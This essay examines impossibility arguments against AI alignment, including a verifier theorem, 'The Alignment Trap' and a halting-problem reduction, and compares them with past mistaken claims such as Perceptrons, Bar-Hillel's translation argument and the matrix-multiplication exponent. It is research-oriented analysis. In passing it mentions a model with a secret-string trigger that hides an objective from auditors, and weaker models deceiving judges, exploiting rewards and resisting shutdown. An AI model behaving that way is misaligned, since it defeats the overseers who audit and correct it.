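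But a verifier that reads $\theta$ just compares it with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and about as fast as a program can be. Agarwal's definition allows such a verifier, because a verifier receives the system itself, though the proof rules it out. The proof concludes that two systems must get the same verdict because the verifier "queries only" a finite set of inputs. That reasoning works only if the verifier can't look inside the systems, and this restriction is not among the theorem's two stated assumptions.

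Even a verifier that can't look inside can settle all or nearly all cases with one query. If $\theta$ has three decimal places, querying the input 0.051 settles every case, because the output is 1 exactly if $\theta$ is at most 0.050. If $\theta$ can be any real number, querying 0.05 settles every case except $\theta = 0.05$.

Agarwal also proves that a verifier with $n$ queries must wrongly reject aligned systems in an interval at least $1/(2(n+1))$ wide, or 0.05 for nine queries. But the proof sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its queries, in the middle of the widest gap they leave. A verifier that knows where the boundary is can put a query next to it.

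The paper's experiment doesn't support the theorem either, although Agarwal takes it as confirmation. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A verifier that calculates bounds from the weights certified up to 49% of the region, but for the whole region it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. This verifier uses the weights to cover infinitely many inputs in one calculation, which the proof assumes no fast verifier can do.

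The verifier failed on the full region at least partly because its bounds are rough. Thirty-two hidden units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so an exact check is easy. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may not have had the property. In that case, no sound verifier should have certified it.

The theorem is still relevant to people who can only send a model messages, like the audit team that failed to find a hidden objective. If a model misbehaves only when it reads one secret string of 20 letters, there are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ strings to try. Agarwal sensibly advises anyone who claims that a system is safe to say which of the three properties they have given up, which inputs the claim covers, and what it leaves out.

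### What "perfect" contributes

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that alignment by machine learning contains a "fundamental logical contradiction". People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules a system should follow, but Yao says they would need that list to produce comprehensive training examples. This would be a contradiction only if learning required comprehensive examples, and Yao also says that models learn by generalising, which means getting cases right that nobody listed. Generalisation can't guarantee that every case will be right, so this is an argument only against perfect safety, which Yao defines as zero harm on every possible input.

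Yao's geometric argument also depends largely on requiring perfection. Yao argues that safe systems have zero volume among all possible systems and are therefore like an infinitely thin target. A diagonal line across a square has zero area too, but anyone can hit it by choosing two equal coordinates. If a small error is acceptable, the line becomes a strip with some area.

Yao anticipates this reply and says that the impossibility results carry over to nonzero error $\varepsilon$ "under general conditions". But Yao uses $\varepsilon$ in two ways. In one definition, it is the share of inputs on which a system acts unsafely. Yao puts the required level at one in a billion, and about three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that a system meets it. That is a lot of testing, and somebody has to recognise every failure, but it isn't logically impossible. The other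 definition, "$\varepsilon$-robust" safety, requires a system to act safely on every input and on every other input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. That doesn't permit a single failure, so results about it don't apply to systems that fail occasionally.

In May 2026 IEEE Spectrum reported that perfect alignment is impossible. The original paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), calls perfect alignment "mathematically unattainable". King's College London, one researcher's university, used similar words in its announcement, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026).

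An earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), sets out the reduction by constructing an agent that simulates a Turing machine. The agent's outputs settle to a constant value if the machine halts and keep changing otherwise, so no algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether its outputs will settle. The paper then extends this result to "any LLM AI agent" and concludes that steering an AI is also impossible.

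Neither step follows. Some agents are easy to predict, and even the constructed agent would settle down if someone gave it a time limit and a fixed final answer. Settling down is also different from being aligned. An agent could settle on a harmful answer, or never settle because it writes a different harmless poem every day. If "perfect alignment" means that people can predict the long-run behaviour of every possible agent, the theorem does rule it out, but a company that wants one agent to behave well doesn't need to predict every possible agent.

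The experiments also show that models can be controlled to a fair degree. In ten debates on subjects such as euthanasia, a person or a deliberately subversive model tried to change the other models' opinions. Commercial models mostly kept to their positions, which the researchers attribute to the models' guardrails.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend using a variety of competing AI systems that keep one another in check, instead of trying to force alignment. In the 2025 version of their paper, they argue that the chance of all the systems turning harmful at once falls exponentially as the number of systems grows. That requires the systems to fail independently, but they also suggest in the same paper that the models' similar answers may come from shared biases in their training data.

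## How much should the failure of past refutations count?

Several of today's impossibility arguments may have true conclusions even though they go beyond their evidence, as *Perceptrons* and the Lighthill report did. Experts were wrong to call layered neural networks and general-purpose programs hopeless, but those two cases are famous partly because the experts were wrong, so they aren't a fair sample of impossibility arguments. We therefore can't use them to conclude, without studying today's arguments, that the people who now call alignment methods hopeless are probably wrong too.

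### What people remember

Suppose researchers have made 100 impossibility arguments, and 20 were wrong. Mistaken experts make a good story, so suppose popular histories retell half of the wrong arguments but only one in twenty of the right ones. Readers will see 10 wrong arguments and 4 right ones, and may conclude that about 71% of such arguments fail, when the true figure is 20%.

Nobody knows how often impossibility arguments fail, because nobody has tracked them from the start. Brcic and Yampolskiy's list of claims about AI dates from 2021, which is too recent to show how the unproved ones will turn out.

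There is also a bias in the other direction, because if a wrong argument persuades everyone to drop an approach, people may never find out that it would have worked. In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy listed approaches to AI that researchers had explored and tentatively rejected, including random search and sequence extrapolation. Random search is still a poor way to solve most problems, but sequence extrapolation (working out what comes next in a series) is roughly what language models learn to do in pretraining. That rejection never became a famous mistake, perhaps because no single book or report was responsible for it.

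True impossibility claims are also easy to miscount, because they look unsettled until someone proves them, which can take a century. A single working example can refute a false one at any time.

### Four problems the Academy turned away

In 1775 the French Royal Academy of Sciences stopped examining attempts to square the circle (to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge). The same resolution also covered perpetual motion machines and methods for trisecting an angle or doubling a cube. *The Banning of Circle Squaring by the French Royal Academy* (Jacob, 2005) studies the decision and its opponents' arguments. The Academy had no proof that the three constructions were impossible, and its critics could fairly have said so.

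It was right about all four. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that a compass and straightedge can't trisect every angle or double a cube, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that they can't square the circle. In the 1840s physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out machines that produce energy from nothing. The second law of thermodynamics soon ruled out engines that run only on the heat of their surroundings. So a long record of failure can be good evidence even before anyone has a proof, though Lighthill had a much shorter record to go on.

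The theorems about geometry are still easy to misapply. Greek geometers could trisect any angle if they used a ruler with two marks on it, so Wantzel's result doesn't stop someone who only needs to divide an angle into thirds.

No general halting test will ever appear, because Alan Turing's 1936 proof holds for computers of any speed. The impossibility of perpetual motion depends on laws of physics as well as definitions, and experimenters have tested those laws in many ways unrelated to perpetual motion machines. Nobody knows of a comparable law about how neural networks learn or what capable agents will do, so critics of alignment methods have to argue without one.

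### The box in the pen

A failed claim about machine translation resembles today's arguments more closely. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) based his argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy called John who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could tell which one the sentence means.

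People know at once which pen is meant, because a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar of the time contained that fact about the world. When Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine such facts, he answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". He added that people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

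Bar-Hillel also warned against being impressed by partial success. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only $3^4 = 81$ translations remain, and the job looks nearly done. He expected the remainder to take many times the effort of all the work before it, and a few percent to be "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

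In one place Bar-Hillel limited his claim to the "foreseeable future". Two years later, he wrote that fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

It has now done so. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews the results of an annual competition in which annotators mark the errors in machine translations and in a human one. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in 2024 the best machine beat it in all three. The human translations were not always good, since between 19% and 87% of their segments contained an error, depending on the language pair. According to *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), machines have overtaken human translators in accuracy, the subject of Bar-Hillel's example, but remain clearly behind in fluency.

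His mistake was much like the one in *Perceptrons*. He correctly described what the programs of his day lacked and identified a solution, but dismissed it in a sentence or two. He didn't consider that a program could acquire something like the encyclopedia from text, as language models do.

### Forecasts by optimists

Two years before Bar-Hillel's paper, newspaper coverage of Rosenblatt's machine included a prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech. Neural networks now do all of this, although they have many trained layers and the 1958 perceptron had one. Someone planning a translation service for the 1960s would still have done far better to listen to Bar-Hillel than to that prediction.

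Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from being able to.

McCarthy named the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell and Simon helped write, as one of the general schemes behind the field's failed predictions. He still thought one such scheme would most likely prove adequate eventually, but asked inventors to express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He also wrote that Lighthill's attack on AI had missed, "but this doesn't prove that everything in AI is ok". Similarly, training on human feedback might still fail to align AI even if every impossibility argument against it turned out to be unsound.

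### An exponent of 9/4

Experts can also be too hopeful about mathematics, where there are no funders to impress. To multiply two tables of numbers (matrices) with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, the method taught in school takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen split each matrix into four blocks and found a way to combine them with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating the trick inside every block reduces the total to about

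$$n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}$$

By 2024 the exponent for matrix multiplication had fallen to about 2.371. It can't go below 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true value. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described opinions on this as depending on "a sense of how the world should be".

OpenAI's answer for the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, which it has formalised in the proof checker Lean. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how the answer came in two parts. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated method that reaches 9/4. Outside researchers soon found their own proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the method before the end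 of the month. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. For matrices with a million rows, an exponent of 2 would have meant about a trillion operations. The new theorem implies that any method needs at least 16 trillion multiplications or divisions.

By that result, the optimists were wrong to assume that decades of progress towards 2 would end at 2. But a pessimist who concluded from the stalled record that the limit was near 2.37 would have been wrong too. In 2021 Quanta Magazine reported that the technique behind decades of improvements had reached its limit with the newest record, but a different technique got past it. In the autumn of 2026 Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that the new technique couldn't go below 9/4. This was again a limit on one technique, but this time it was also the limit for every algorithm. Telling the two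 cases apart required a proof that covers every algorithm, and nobody could have done it by looking at how earlier limits had fared.

Papert had learned a similar lesson from perceptrons. He and Minsky had worked on them for years, yet some of their conjectures took years more to prove, and others turned out to be seriously flawed. He came away with "a deep respect" for the difficulty of being sure what a computational system can or cannot do, though chapter 13 of *Perceptrons* shows less of this respect than it should.

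### Seventeen years

A wrong refutation can still hold long enough to matter. Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the spread of backpropagation, and Bar-Hillel's claim held for about sixty. In the meantime, his practical advice to have a person correct the machine's translation was sound.

OpenAI claimed in 2023 that feedback training won't scale. If that claim also took seventeen years to overturn, the remedy would arrive in 2040. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that may be far too late. They think that unless developers deliberately slow down, an AI system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They say companies are not on track to align such a system.

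Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects more time. Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). On that estimate, a remedy that took as long to arrive as backpropagation did would come just as it became necessary.

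AI systems may find a way around an impossibility argument sooner than people would. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. At that rate, seventeen years of research would take ten. Erdil describes a more extreme possibility, in which AI systems improve themselves so quickly that ten years of progress take six months, but doubts that the evidence for it is strong enough. If it happened, seventeen years of research would take about ten months.

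This helps less than it seems to. Suppose a remedy needs $S$ years of work at the old pace and dangerous systems need $C$. If AI makes both kinds of research $k$ times as fast, they arrive after

$$\frac{S}{k} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{C}{k}$$

years, so whichever would have come first still does. The remedy gains ground only if safety research speeds up more than the rest, or if developers slow the rest down.

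Whether safety research can speed up further depends on what is holding it back. Papert said the demonstrations of 1986 could have run on the computers of 1970, so the field had lacked an idea, and thousands of automated researchers might find a missing idea quickly. Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia required enormous quantities of digital text and computing power, which no number of clever researchers could have supplied in 1965. Alignment often lacks a trustworthy measure of success. Automated researchers have done well where they had one, such as proof checkers in mathematics, but nobody has an equivalent for checking whether a model is honest. Faster research may also produce a larger number of sound impossibility proofs. For example, the AI work on matrix multiplication produced a better algorithm in October and a proof of its limits in November.

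### One critical attempt

Neural networks survived decades of failure because failed attempts did little harm. Widrow could try, give up and move to antennas, and others could try again twenty years later. Yudkowsky thinks alignment offers no such second chances, because a method must work the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everyone, after being tested only on systems too weak to do so.

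If this is right, the historical comparison is much less reassuring, because an approach that eventually succeeds after many failures is not much use to people who can't tolerate those failures.

Christiano replied in 2022 that he agreed about the first critical attempt but thought people could learn more before it than Yudkowsky did. Weaker systems can deceive their judges, exploit their rewards and resist shutdown on a small scale, and researchers can practise on them. Yudkowsky answers that the dangerous system differs in a crucial respect, since it could get away with what the weaker ones couldn't. How well the lessons carry over is an empirical question that will be hard to settle in advance, because the only conclusive test is to run the dangerous system, which nobody wants to do.

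The stakes affect what people should do about an impossibility argument, but they don't make it any more likely to be true. Suppose a method works with probability $p$. Relying on it gains $B$ if it works and loses $L$ if it fails, so it is worth relying on only if

$$pB > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

If the loss from failure is 99 times the gain from success, relying on the method is justified only if $p$, the probability that it works, is above 99%. Someone who gives it a 10% chance should not rely on it. But the cost of research is far smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. If 10% is instead the chance that more research will make the method reliable, that research is worth funding whenever success would be worth more than ten times its cost. People who treat these two decisions as one abandon research because of an argument that only justifies caution about deployment.

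Mistaken pessimism also does harm. Researchers leave, students choose other subjects, and the approach may not recover in time. Developers would still train models on human feedback, because it makes the models useful, but fewer people would be looking for what goes wrong.

Critics have two fair answers. Good researchers are scarce, and anyone working on a hopeless method is not working on a better one. Visible safety research may also reassure companies and governments that it is fine to press on. That second worry is weaker because pressing on and giving up are not the only choices. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases Christiano as seeing a 50% chance of disaster if developers go ahead as fast as they can. He wants them to pause progress on frontier algorithms and put the effort into security and alignment until those are ready.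 Someone who thinks a method won't work in time can therefore ask for more time instead of giving up on the method.

### A reader who knows only the history

If an argument is a valid theorem, the failure of past refutations is no reason to doubt what it proves, even for someone who hasn't examined it. Nothing that happened after *Perceptrons* was published disproved its theorems.

The comparison gives some reason to doubt the step from the evidence to a sweeping conclusion. Capable experts have taken that step and been wrong, sometimes after identifying the way around the problem themselves. But a reader would have heard of *Perceptrons* whether such arguments fail often or rarely, so knowing about it is weak evidence of how often they fail. A reader who thought a claim was 60% likely to be true might reasonably lower that to 50%. Lowering it to 10% would require something like a representative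 sample of similar arguments in which nine out of ten had failed, and no such sample exists.

The same history slightly favours critics who claim that a method won't work in time. Bar-Hillel, Minsky and Papert misjudged what could ever work but were right about the next ten years, and Lighthill's forecast about general learning systems held for the rest of the century.

Spending an hour reading the argument itself is more useful than making any of these adjustments. A reader who did so in 1960 would have found Bar-Hillel's remark about the encyclopedia, and a reader of *Perceptrons* in 1969 would have found the words "intuitive judgement".
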